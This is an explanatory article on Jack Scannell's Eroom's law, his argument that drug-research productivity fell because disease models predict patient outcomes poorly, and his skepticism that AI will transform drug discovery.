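# Jack Scannell on Eroom's law and whether AI will transform drug discovery

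## Jack Scannell and the falling output of drug research since 1950

Eroom's law is the observation that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research and development (R&D) spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist turned drug-industry analyst, coined the term in 2012 with three co-authors. He has spent much of the time since trying to work out why the industry got less for its money even as its tools improved, and his answer has made him doubt the boldest forecasts for AI in medicine.

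Scannell studied medical sciences at Cambridge and took a doctorate in neuroscience at Oxford, according to the National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp*. He joined the Boston Consulting Group and then, from about 2005 to 2019, worked on and off in equity research, for a time running the European healthcare team at Sanford Bernstein. In between, he led discovery biology at e-Therapeutics, an Oxford biotech firm. He told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the long-run productivity figures he saw as an analyst were "very depressing", and they led him to set up a small consultancy on how well laboratory tests predict what happens in patients. In 2022 he co-founded Etheros, which he now runs and which is developing small molecules that mimic an enzyme, for use in neurodegenerative disease.

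### From target to approval

A modern drug project usually starts with a target, most often a single protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. They search for compounds or antibodies that act on it, called "hits", and chemists turn hits into "leads" by repeatedly designing, making and testing new versions. At this stage they test in disease models, which are stand-ins for patients such as cells in a dish, mice or computer simulations. Here, "candidate" means any compound, antibody or target that might lead to a useful medicine.

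If a candidate does well enough, the company tries it in people. Phase I trials mainly check safety, Phase II trials look for the first evidence of benefit, and Phase III trials are large studies meant to confirm it. The company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, for approval. The whole process often takes more than ten years, and about 90 percent of the projects that reach human trials fail. Scannell remarks that nearly all of those failures had presumably worked pretty well in the mice and cell lines. Companies have to recover the money spent on failures from the drugs that succeed, so most of what a new drug is said to cost was spent on other drugs.

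### The 2012 paper

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell, Alex Blanckley, Helen Boldon and Brian Warrington divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted R&D spending. They counted small molecules and biologics (drugs such as antibodies, which living cells produce). The ratio fell about 80-fold in sixty years. By 2010 each new drug cost $2.17 billion in R&D, including failures, according to figures in *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post about the paper on the blog Soft Machines. An 80-fold fall implies a cost of roughly $27 million in 1950, adjusted for inflation.

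Nearly all of this fall in productivity comes from rising R&D spending per drug. Scannell points out in his 2023 essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, that the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, with no lasting rise or fall until about 2010. The essay puts the fall in productivity at "roughly a hundredfold", which is what an exact halving every nine years would give. If approvals are level and productivity halves every nine years, real spending must grow by about 8 percent a year, and it did so for two generations.

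In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues checked whether the pattern was an artifact of how they drew it. One terrible decade among several ordinary ones could produce a long downward line, so they calculated the rate of decline over separate ten-year windows and found it fairly similar throughout. They also tried a five-year lag between spending and approvals, because this year's approvals result from money spent years ago, and dividing them by this year's larger budget makes the industry look worse than it is. The decline remained. When spending doubles every nine years, the budget of five years ago is smaller by a factor of 2 to the power 5/9, or about 1.5, so the lag raises every point on the line by about half without changing the rate of decline.

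The paper became famous for contrasting this decline with the improvement in research methods. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods raised the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year about 800-fold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. Screening, protein crystallography and computational chemistry also improved enormously. If these activities had limited the supply of new drugs, drugs should have become far cheaper to find. Either these steps were never the bottleneck, or something else was getting worse fast enough to outweigh the improvements.

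Scannell has acknowledged that the measure is crude. It counts every drug equally, although a handful account for much of the medical and financial value. The spending figures are also incomplete. They come from a trade association's survey of its own members, while the approvals cover every company, and they leave out publicly funded research. Both omissions understate the cost of a drug. The standard for approval has also changed. Before 1962, US law did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked, which accounts for some of the high productivity of the 1950s. These problems are good reasons not to rely on the exact 80-fold figure, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain away a fall of that size. Quite different measures, such as financial returns since 2000, have also declined.

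### Four causes

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes to explain why the decline was so large and so gradual, but did not try to estimate how much each contributed.

They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. New pop songs would be hard to sell if the whole Beatles catalogue were free and nobody ever tired of it. Drug companies are in that position because a drug gets much cheaper when its patent expires but works as well as before. In the paper's example, patients with ulcers or reflux can already take cheap generic versions of two very good classes of acid-blocking drug, so a new one that would have made a fortune in 1975 now has to compete with those. Generics often settle at around a tenth of the branded price. They made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent now. Old drugs reduce productivity by raising the standard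 a new drug must meet in the same disease and by driving companies toward diseases where nobody has had much success. In the 2023 essay, Scannell ranks this problem as arguably the most important cause.

The "cautious regulator" problem is a ratchet, in which regulators add requirements but seldom remove them. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, which made companies show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Later scandals led to further requirements, each of which makes trials longer and more expensive. Scannell has since said that he might rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect what society will tolerate, and few people would want to go back to 1950, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material". He does think the old way was productive. He told the National Academies that drug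 research in the 1950s was dangerous for its subjects, but the cycles were short, and "humans are very good models of humans." Accumulating requirements explain the steady decline better than the 1962 law alone, since a single law should produce a single step.

"Throw money at it" is the habit of meeting every difficulty with more staff and a bigger budget. It was a reasonable habit from the 1960s, where Scannell's data begin, until about 2000. The industry earned unusually good returns on its R&D in that period, so companies that spent more generally did well, and a large research budget was a mark of status. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending, but by 2023 it was less than R&D spending. Scannell sees the same habit in cancer research today, where high US prices have attracted so much capital that a great many drug candidates are aimed at a limited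 set of targets. If approvals are flat, rising spending is itself the decline in approvals per dollar, and one of the other three causes has to explain why the extra money bought so little.

Scannell has since done the most with the last of these, the "basic research–brute force" bias. It is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a drug will prove safe and effective in a person. In high-throughput screening, robots test huge libraries of compounds against an isolated protein and pick out those that bind it most strongly. James Black worked differently in the 1960s and 1970s, when he developed beta-blockers for the heart and then the first modern acid-blocking drugs. His team tested beta-blockers on beating guinea pig heart tissue. Warrington, later a co-author of the 2012 paper, worked with Black on the acid blockers, and Scannell recalls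 that they did some of the optimization in live animals, where they could measure the drop in stomach acid, the way the body handled the compound and the side effects together. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but the chemists learned about everything that mattered. Early target-based projects optimized for binding strength first and left the rest for later, and often ended up with compounds so poor in other respects that further chemistry could not fix them.

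The main evidence for this cause is that the success rate of drugs in clinical trials stayed flat for about fifty years while screening tools improved greatly. This is suggestive but can't be conclusive, because companies were moving into harder diseases over the same period, and better tools could have kept the success rate from dropping. Scannell still thinks the label is right, but says he would now describe what it covers in terms of how well the tests predict results in patients.

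### Low-hanging fruit

Many people's first explanation for Eroom's law is simpler than any of these. They think the easy drugs were discovered first. In their 2012 paper, Scannell and his co-authors considered this explanation secondary, for several reasons.

One reason to doubt the low-hanging fruit explanation is that it tends to be circular, since we call a drug low-hanging fruit because it was found early. Old discoveries also look easier than they were, and Scannell often points out that drug innovation seems far more predictable in retrospect than it does to the people attempting it. Another reason is that many possible drugs still seem to be undiscovered. Chemists could make a practically infinite number of compounds, and many plausible targets have no drug yet.

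Scannell and his co-authors also distinguished the low-hanging fruit problem from the Beatles problem, since the two are easy to confuse. The first means that the remaining drugs are harder to find, while the second means that they are worth less because of the drugs already discovered. For example, once several good blood pressure treatments exist and their patents have expired, the commercial value of an undiscovered one drops to nearly nothing, even if it would be easy to find. Scannell notes that oil is different because people burn each barrel, so the next one keeps its value.

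These objections count against the crude version of the theory, in which the industry is running out of targets or molecules, but they don't refute a better version that Scannell's later writing comes close to supplying. In 2023 he listed the exhaustion of opportunities as one of two broad explanations for the decline. He argued that the remaining diseases tend to resist drugs or to be hard to reproduce well in the laboratory, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some metastatic cancers. This claim about how hard the remaining diseases are to treat isn't circular, because one can judge whether a disease has a good laboratory model without knowing when its drugs appeared.

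Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* also gives evidence from outside medicine. It reviews work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the research effort behind each further improvement has kept rising across very different fields. In semiconductors, for example, chips kept doubling under Moore's law only because the industry put more and more research into each doubling. Moore's law and Eroom's law therefore differ partly because Moore's law tracks output, while Eroom's law tracks output per dollar. Cheap generics cannot explain the rising research effort in semiconductors, so a general tendency for progress to get harder probably affects drug research too, in addition to the special economics of expired patents.

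### After 2010

The downward trend stopped almost exactly where the 2012 paper's data ended. *Breaking Eroom's law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues, found a modest rise in new drugs per billion dollars over the following decade. Ringel and the two colleagues worked for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies and whose healthcare practice paid for the research, but other evidence supports the finding. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (2023), by Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, followed 16 of the largest companies from 2001 to 2020. Between the first decade and the second, the firms' combined R&D spending rose by about 40 percent and their yearly output of new drugs by about 70 percent. That is a gain of roughly a fifth in drugs per dollar, before correcting for inflation, which is tiny compared with the earlier 80-fold fall.

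Ringel, Scannell and their colleagues offered three main reasons. Companies had better information from human genetics about which mechanisms cause disease, and in which patients. They moved toward rare diseases, many of which have a simple genetic basis that makes them easier to model. And managers made better decisions, especially by stopping weak projects sooner. Schuhmacher and colleagues describe this last change as a shift from "progression-seeking" to "truth-seeking" behavior.

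Part of the uptick came from companies moving to drugs for rare diseases, and the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose. If a company develops two drugs for rare diseases instead of one for a common illness, the count of new drugs goes up even if fewer patients are eligible for them. The uptick would be smaller if it were measured in patients, though the extra drugs are valuable to people with rare diseases who had no treatment.

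Drug approvals have stayed high. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*, and about half were for rare diseases (Eglovitch, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, 2026). That total was close to the average for the previous five years and well above the average of 38 a year since 2007, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). The FDA's list for 2026 had already reached 46 by October 9, and Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), which tracks that list, showed 57 by November 24. The record is 59, set in 2018 (Hume, *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, 2026). These counts exclude vaccines and cell and gene therapies, which a separate part of the FDA handles (SCI, *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*). They therefore omit the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, perhaps the most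 valuable pharmaceutical products of the century so far.

R&D spending has kept pace with approvals, though. Of the 20 drug companies with the largest R&D budgets, 17 spent more in 2025 than the year before, according to *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, by the consultancy Deloitte. Deloitte puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion, up from $2.23 billion in 2024. (Schuhmacher and colleagues arrive at $6.16 billion for their 16 companies. They divide all R&D spending by the number of drugs launched, whereas Deloitte uses the larger number of drugs in late-stage development.) In the interview with Lubroth, his most recent assessment, Scannell says that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since 2010. Since approvals are about double their old level, real spending must have roughly doubled too.

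Investors care about a different ratio, profit over spending. For decades, growing profits covered the growing cost of R&D, but from about 2000 they no longer did, and returns began to fall. Deloitte estimates the return that the largest companies can expect on their late-stage drugs, expressed like an interest rate on the money they put in. According to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, this estimate fell from 10.1 percent in 2010 to 1.5 percent in 2019. It has been erratic since.

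| Year | New drugs approved by the FDA | Deloitte's projected return on R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 37 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 55 | 4.3% |
| 2024 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 2025 | 46 | 7.0% |
| 2026 | 57 (to November 24) | not yet published |

The jump in 2021 and the collapse in 2022 happened largely because Covid-19 products entered the late-stage pipeline, then won approval and dropped out of the calculation. The recovery since then owes most to the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes and their close relatives, which account for about 38 percent of the revenue Deloitte expects from the whole 2025 pipeline. Without them, the projected return for 2025 is 2.9 percent, down from 3.8 percent the year before. Scannell thinks returns in recent years have probably been below the cost of capital, which would mean the average dollar put into drug research has earned less than investors could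 have expected elsewhere at similar risk.

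## Why Scannell puts better tests ahead of more tests

Drug companies can test candidates far faster and more cheaply than they could in 1950. Scannell thinks this has helped so little because the tests are often poor guides to how drugs will work in patients. Everyone in the industry accepts that good tests are better than bad ones, but he told Lubroth that people miss that "marginally better models are much better than marginally worse models." In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley used fairly standard statistics to work out how much better.

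### The model

In their model, each candidate has a true usefulness in patients, R, which nobody learns until late in human trials, if ever, and a score, Y, on whatever the company uses to choose between candidates. Scannell calls anything that produces such a score a "decision tool", including cell cultures, mice, computer simulations, AI systems and the votes of a management committee. Both R and Y follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Scannell calls the correlation between them, ρ, the tool's predictive validity. A tool with a ρ of 1 ranks candidates in exactly the order of their usefulness, while a tool with a ρ of 0 does no better than choosing at random.

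The company takes a candidate forward if its score reaches a threshold y, and the candidate is good if its usefulness reaches a threshold r. The share of chosen candidates that really are good is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

The denominator is the chance that a candidate picked at random scores well enough to go forward, and the numerator is the chance that it does so and is also good. Stricter regulators and better existing drugs raise r, which makes good candidates rarer. A test can therefore seem to get worse over the years even if it hasn't changed.

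The threshold y also reflects throughput, the number of candidates a company can test for each one it chooses. A company that accepts only scores more than 2.32 standard deviations above the mean takes the top 1 percent, so it has to test about 100 candidates per choice. At 3.09, it takes the top 0.1 percent and has to test about 1,000. In this model, faster screening helps only by letting the company set a higher threshold.

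The table applies the formula to two invented cases, which do not come from the paper.

| Good candidates | Tested per candidate chosen | ρ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 0.6 | 5.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 0.5 | 5.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 23% |

When only 1 in 100,000 candidates is good, a company that picks the top one in a million using a test with a ρ of 0.5 is right about 2 percent of the time, which is 2,000 times better than chance. Raising ρ to 0.6 makes it right 5.4 percent of the time. To reach 5.4 percent with ρ still at 0.5, the company would have to test almost 100 million candidates for each one it picks, so raising the correlation by 0.1 helps as much as testing nearly 100 times as many candidates.

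This happens because a candidate's expected usefulness is its score multiplied by ρ. Candidates in the top millionth score almost 5 standard deviations above average, so an extra 0.1 of correlation adds about half a standard deviation to their expected usefulness. Testing ten times as many candidates raises the winning scores by only a little over 0.4 standard deviations, because very high scores are scarce, and at a ρ of 0.5 expected usefulness rises by only half that amount. The bigger screen also finds only one good candidate per 1.75 billion tested, against one per 18 million for the better test, because a very strict threshold rejects nearly all the good candidates along with the bad.

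Higher throughput helps more than better tests when good candidates are common and the company is not very selective. With good candidates at 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 100 chosen, the extra 0.1 of correlation raises PPV from 13 to 19 percent, but testing ten times as many candidates raises it to 23 percent. Scannell and Bosley say that 0.1 of correlation beats tenfold throughput over "much of" the range they studied, and the increase in throughput needed to match it varies a lot within that range. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), a review by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example in which good candidates are 1 in 1,000 and the company chooses 1 of every 10,000 it tests. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 in that case doubles PPV from 5 to 10 percent, as much as a fortyfold increase in throughput would.

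Better tests also make extra screening more valuable. Suppose good candidates are again 1 in 100,000, and a company increases the number it tests per choice from 10,000 to a million. Its PPV rises from about 0.02 to 0.04 percent if ρ is 0.2, but from about 7 to 65 percent if ρ is 0.9. Scannell told Lubroth that the best thing is "quality plus quantity", but he advises getting the quality first.

Real projects use several tests in a row. Scannell and Bosley modeled a series of four, starting with a set of candidates of which a tenth were good. Each test passed the top-scoring tenth of the candidates it received. When the test scores correlated at 0.9 with each other and with usefulness, a company had to screen 22 candidates for each success, and 9 percent of its final choices were bad. When they correlated at 0.3, it had to screen about 739, and 52 percent were bad.

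A second test helps most when it goes wrong for different reasons than the first. If it mostly repeats the first test and gives the company little information about patients, it can even make the final choices worse. Scannell says this reasoning drew him to the compounds that Etheros is developing, which had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded studies of very different injuries in macaques, rats, mice and pigs. Each animal model is probably wrong about people in its own way, which he calls "uncorrelated wrongness". But one neuroscientist led all 12 studies, so they may share some errors.

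### Good models retire themselves

The arithmetic shows that a modest fall in predictive validity could cancel out enormous gains in speed, but not that such a fall took place. Scannell and Bosley suggest that it did, because once a good disease model has led to effective drugs, researchers have less need for it. The models still in use then tend to be the less predictive ones, for diseases that still lack good treatments.

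Good models lead to good drugs, which succeed in trials and eventually become cheap generics. Researchers then have little reason to use those models again. *Better engine, worse compass*, a University of Oxford press release on the paper, gives the example of dogs, which predicted very well how drugs for stomach acid would work in people. Those drugs are now sold over the counter, so the dog model is little needed. Bad models don't lead to drugs that work, so the disease stays untreated and researchers keep using the models because they have nothing better. The average model in use therefore gets worse over time, even if no single model does.

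This is the better version of the low-hanging fruit theory, in which good models run out. It also fits the rise in approvals after 2010, which Scannell and Bosley credit to better models.

Their second explanation is that companies chose worse models. Screening against isolated proteins produces big numbers that a manager can report to the board, whereas predictive validity is an educated guess. Companies also moved further away from testing compounds in people. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, point out that every major class of antidepressant came from giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Scannell said in 2016 that nobody knew how much of the decline came from using up good models and how much from choosing poor ones, and he doesn't seem to have settled it since. The answer affects what to do next, because a company can stop using a badly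 chosen model immediately, but somebody has to invent a replacement for one that has been used up.

### Antibiotics, hepatitis C and cancer

The 2022 review supports the theory with several historical examples, the most striking of which is antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes on mice infected with streptococcus and found the first sulfa drug. A test on bacteria in a dish would have missed it, because the dye works only after the body converts it into its active form. In the 1990s and early 2000s, companies screened libraries totaling about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screens and got five leads, but no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into trials. Compounds that stuck to the isolated protein often couldn't get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumped them out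 again.

Scannell and colleagues suppose that Domagk's mice had a predictive validity of 0.8 and the modern screens 0.2. If 1 compound in 1,000 is good, the formula gives the top 1 in 200 from the mice roughly an 11 percent chance of being good, against about 2 percent for the top one in ten million from the screens. Those correlations are guesses, and the comparison isn't quite fair. The modern screens used chemical libraries poorly suited to bacteria, and the companies wanted drugs that worked against many species. Domagk also had no earlier antibiotics to compete with. The reviewers reply that the industry found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics from the 1940s to the 1960s with methods much like his. That is a good answer to the point about many species, but it doesn't address the lack of competition.

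Hepatitis C is probably the best of the cases, because the obstacle came first, then the new model, then the drugs. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly get it to grow in cells, so they had no practical way to test antiviral drugs. About a decade later, a German group built "replicons", cut-down versions of the viral genome that copy themselves reliably inside liver cells and can carry a gene that makes the cell glow. Companies used them in developing the whole first wave of drugs that attack the virus directly, and those drugs now cure the infection quickly. The replicon was less lifelike than the whole virus, but it kept the parts that mattered, gave a clear signal and was suited to mass screening.

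Cancer drug screening shows how a model can predict well for some patients and poorly for others. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds against two fast-growing mouse leukemias, and in 1985 it switched to 60 human cell lines, which also grew quickly. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The screens found drugs that kill rapidly dividing cells. These drugs can cure childhood leukemias, Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but do little for most people with advanced cancer. Scannell and colleagues say that most cancers lay outside the models' "domain of validity", the range of conditions in which their predictions hold. Doctors had known since the 1960s that growth rate predicts how a cancer responds to such drugs, so this criticism isn't only hindsight, but knowing that a model is bad for colon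 cancer doesn't give researchers a better one.

### How far the argument holds

The biggest problem is that hardly anyone can measure ρ. To measure it properly, a company would have to give patients a representative sample of drug candidates, including ones its tests rejected, but companies give patients only the candidates that pass. Small differences in ρ matter a lot in the model, but companies usually can't detect them. By a standard statistical calculation, telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.6 would take about 760 compounds for each tool, all with known results in patients. Scannell and Bosley put the number of approved drug molecules in all of medicine at around 1,000.

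Models are hardest to check for the diseases that most need better ones. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* (2009) points out that a disease with only a few weak treatments offers almost nothing to calibrate a model against. The same review adds that researchers who rely too heavily on predictive validity may miss drugs that work in a new way, since a model that detects existing drugs won't necessarily detect them.

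The historical decline in predictive validity is an inference, because nobody has a record of average ρ by decade. The model also allows another explanation. If old drugs and regulators keep raising r, good candidates get rarer and PPV falls even when ρ stays the same. Flat success rates in trials don't show which explanation is right. The analysis that comes closest to doing so, which the 2022 review cites, covers about 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease. Some always succeeded, such as proton pump inhibitors for duodenal ulcers, and some always failed, such as drugs that block NMDA receptors for stroke. We would expect this pattern if models vary greatly in quality, but it could also arise because some diseases are more treatable than others.

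The results also depend on good candidates being rare. Scannell and colleagues limit them to cases where fewer than about 10 percent of candidates would succeed, which means laboratory and animal work much more than late human trials. Even in early research, quantity can pay if the scoring tool is decent. In *DrugGym* (2024), a simulation of drug discovery programs, scoring 20 molecules for every one tested raised the success rate from 7 to 73 percent on a budget of 200 molecules. (These were successes inside a simulation, so they leave out whether the drug would help a patient.)

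The model also compares benefits without costs. A company knows roughly what it would pay to screen ten times as many compounds, but nobody knows what it would cost to raise ρ by 0.1 for Alzheimer's disease, or whether that is possible at any price. I take the work as strong evidence that model quality deserves more funding, and weaker evidence about how many drugs that funding would produce.

### Grading models and pricing them

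Scannell responds to the measurement problem by arguing that a rough estimate is better than none, especially when so few companies have tried. The 2022 review recommends grading each disease model on how closely its biology matches the human disease, whether its doses and outcomes match those of a real trial, how carefully researchers run the experiments, and where its domain of validity ends. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to adapt the criteria and then a week or two to grade each rodent model, which would cost very little compared with a failed trial.

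Stroke research shows what this could catch. By 2007, scientists had reported promising animal results for at least 883 treatments and had tried 97 of them in people, but only two clearly worked. With tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, researchers typically gave the first dose ten minutes after the stroke in animal studies but five hours after it in human trials. They could have spotted that mismatch without knowing ρ. Yet when researchers looked at 28 of the dossiers that companies give to doctors before Phase I trials, fewer than a third gave reasons for the choice of animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.

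When enough drugs have already been tested in people, companies can measure more directly how well a test predicts results in patients. *Assessing Scientific Soundness and Translational Value of Animal Studies on DPP4 Inhibitors* (2021) compared how the same diabetes drugs performed in animals and in patients, and found that the main bottleneck was access to the data. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, tested a small device lined with living human liver cells. They ran 27 drugs with known effects on the liver through 870 chips, without telling the people handling the chips which drug was which. The chip identified 87 percent of the toxic drugs and raised no false alarms. The team, which included Scannell, estimated that wide use would be worth over $3 billion a year to the industry. Many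 of its members work for the chip's maker, Emulate, and 27 drugs is a small sample for such an estimate.

A company with a better test may still struggle to show investors what the test is worth. The standard way to value a drug in development multiplies the eventual payoff by the chance of passing each stage, then subtracts the expected costs. Suppose one in five drugs entering a trial is good. An accurate trial might pass 90 percent of the good drugs and 27.5 percent of the bad ones, while a useless trial passes 40 percent of each. Both pass 40 percent overall, so the standard method gives them the same value. But 45 percent of the drugs that pass the accurate trial are good, compared with 20 percent for the useless one.

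Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, fix this by separating the result a trial reports, the true effect it was meant to measure, and the drug's real capacity to succeed. The value of a better tool is then the increase in the drug's final chance of paying off, multiplied by what the drug would earn. A tool that adds one percentage point for a drug that would earn $100 million is worth $1 million. The 2022 review, using a simpler financial model, found that raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 across all the work before Phase I was worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug launched.

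Some improvements are worth much less, though. In one of Mellnik and Scannell's examples, going from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of a profitable drug by 18 percent, but going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by only 1.5 percent. The trial in this example passes 39 percent of drugs, but only about 2 percent of drugs are good enough to make money. Even if the trial were perfect, only about 6 percent of the drugs it passed would be good enough, so an excellent test is worth little to a company that passes so many drugs.

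Scannell thinks companies would still spend too little on models even if they could price them, because they can't keep the benefits. A company can patent a molecule, but if it spends years building a better cancer model and uses it to find a target, its rivals learn the target as soon as it publishes early trial results. They can then make their own drugs without having paid for the model. Gilead's hepatitis C drug was profitable enough to cause a political row over its price, but few politicians have heard of the replicons that made it possible. Academics have little reason to fill the gap, since checking whether a mouse responds to old drugs the way patients did is slow and rarely makes a career. Scannell told Lubroth that specialists often know their models are poor but seldom admit it, because they fear that managers will cut their programs.

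He has an interest here too, because he has sold advice to firms that market disease models, and several of his co-authors on the review have similar ties. But the incentive problem is familiar in economics and doesn't depend on his figures. He and his co-authors mainly propose that companies that dominate a disease area share the cost of better models, as they already do for some basic data and standards, if competition law allows it.

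## Why Scannell doubts that AI will transform drug discovery

In Scannell's model, AI can help a drug company either by letting it test more candidates or by making the tests better at predicting what happens in patients. He suspects that much of the AI work of the past ten years has only increased the number of tests. He told Lubroth that he generally feels like a techno-optimist and that many of the new tools are "incredibly useful", but he called the wilder forecasts for AI in drug research "just preposterous".

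### How his view has changed

In the 2022 review, Scannell and colleagues treated AI as one more decision tool and declined to speculate about its prospects. They thought that debates about productivity paid too much attention to technologies and too little to decisions. But in his 2023 essay for the OECD, Scannell expected AI to be "incrementally helpful but not revolutionary". He thought it would matter in certain niches, especially drug chemistry, but that its effect on the whole industry's productivity was "likely to be modest in the near term". His two main reasons were that AI was making most of its progress in steps that weren't holding drug research back, and that the biological data were poor.

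In August 2026 he wrote *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a Perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, with Andreas Bender, whose work he had relied on in that essay, and others. The economist Robert Solow once remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the article discusses why the same is true of AI in the drug industry. According to a summary by co-author David Shaywitz (2026) in *AI in Drug R&D*, the evidence that AI has made a difference to patients is "disappointingly limited".

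Scannell has kept both of his 2023 arguments. In the interview with Lubroth, also from 2026, he added two more, about who profits from AI and how long an industry takes to reorganize around a new technology. He also named AI companies he admires. He once described the near-term effect as modest, but now says the path of change is "very difficult to call". AI improved greatly between the essay and the interview, but he has had little to retract because most of his case concerns data, trials and markets.

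### Earlier leaps in technology

Scannell's historical argument starts from Eroom's law, the observation that drugs kept getting more expensive to develop even as research tools such as DNA sequencing improved enormously. According to Scannell and Singh, X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of proteins, became about 10,000 times more efficient. AI is another such improvement, so anyone who expects it to raise output per dollar should explain why it will succeed where the others failed.

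This is a fair argument about the burden of proof. In a talk about the 2022 review, Scannell said there are really only two ways to explain why output has fallen while tools have improved. Either the opportunities have run out or the industry has switched to worse methods, and the more someone rejects one explanation, the more they have to accept the other. Someone who believes AI will transform drug discovery should be able to say which of these problems it will fix.

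The argument is weaker as a forecast. Nobody knows what drugs would cost today without the earlier tools. If cheap generics and stricter regulation had pushed costs up a thousandfold while better tools cut them tenfold, the record would look the same. Sequencing also helped eventually. Scannell himself credits human genetics with part of the rise in approvals after 2010, mostly for rare diseases. If AI follows that precedent, it will bring benefits, though they could come late and unevenly.

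AI may also differ in scope, because a sequencing machine speeds up one step, whereas an AI system might help choose the target, design the molecule, plan the trial and decide when to give up. Scannell replies that much of what people now call AI, such as computational chemistry and biostatistics, has been part of drug research for decades. He adds that biologists and computer scientists worked together on predicting protein shapes for seventy years, and productivity fell for most of that time. This is a good reply about protein structures, but it is less convincing about general-purpose systems that can read the literature, write code and plan experiments, because drug research has never had anything much like them.

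### Better molecules and Phase II failures

AI does best when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and fast feedback. In drug research, those conditions exist mainly in chemistry, but most of the costly failures come later, in Phase II trials. Scannell and his co-authors conclude that AI is making its largest gains where they do relatively little to increase the industry's output.

The Perspective models equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages of drug development. Better success rates in human trials help the most, especially around Phase II. Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano had already concluded similarly, in the first part of a two-part review, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021), that good decisions about which compound to take forward matter more than speed or cost. In another OECD essay, Szalay calculates that cutting the failure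 rate by a fifth at every step, for instance from 30 to 24 percent, would halve the cost of a project. At the earliest steps, however, saving money on experiments matters more than avoiding failures.

Phase II matters so much because the same proportional cut in failures helps more at a stage where more drugs fail. Suppose 70 percent of drugs fail in Phase II and 10 percent fail at some other stage. Cutting failures by a fifth raises the Phase II pass rate from 30 to 44 percent, so nearly 50 percent more drugs get through. At the other stage, the pass rate rises from 90 to 92 percent, so only about 2 percent more get through.

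The Perspective also contrasts drugs with ligands, which are molecules that bind to a target. Public databases list more than a million biologically active ligands, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, have little effect on most other proteins, be safe and help the patient. AI could therefore find many more ligands without producing many more drugs. However, the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure how hard it is to turn a ligand into a drug, because chemists make many ligands as close variants of one another within a single project and never intend most of those to become drugs.

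There is good evidence that choosing the right biology matters. Drugs are about 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supports their target, according to *Sources & Evidence*, a review of research on why drugs fail. But as Shaywitz notes, a drug with the right target can still fail in Phase II because too little of it reaches the tissue or the trial is badly designed. Better chemistry could prevent some of those failures, as well as making early research cheaper. Trial results so far fit Scannell's view, since AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase I more often than the historical average but Phase II only about as often, according to *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025).

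### Learning from bad disease models

An AI system learns to predict whatever its training data measures. For diseases that still lack good treatments, much of that data comes from disease models that have failed to pick out good drugs, so the system learns to predict the results of bad tests. Scannell told Lubroth that this "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second."

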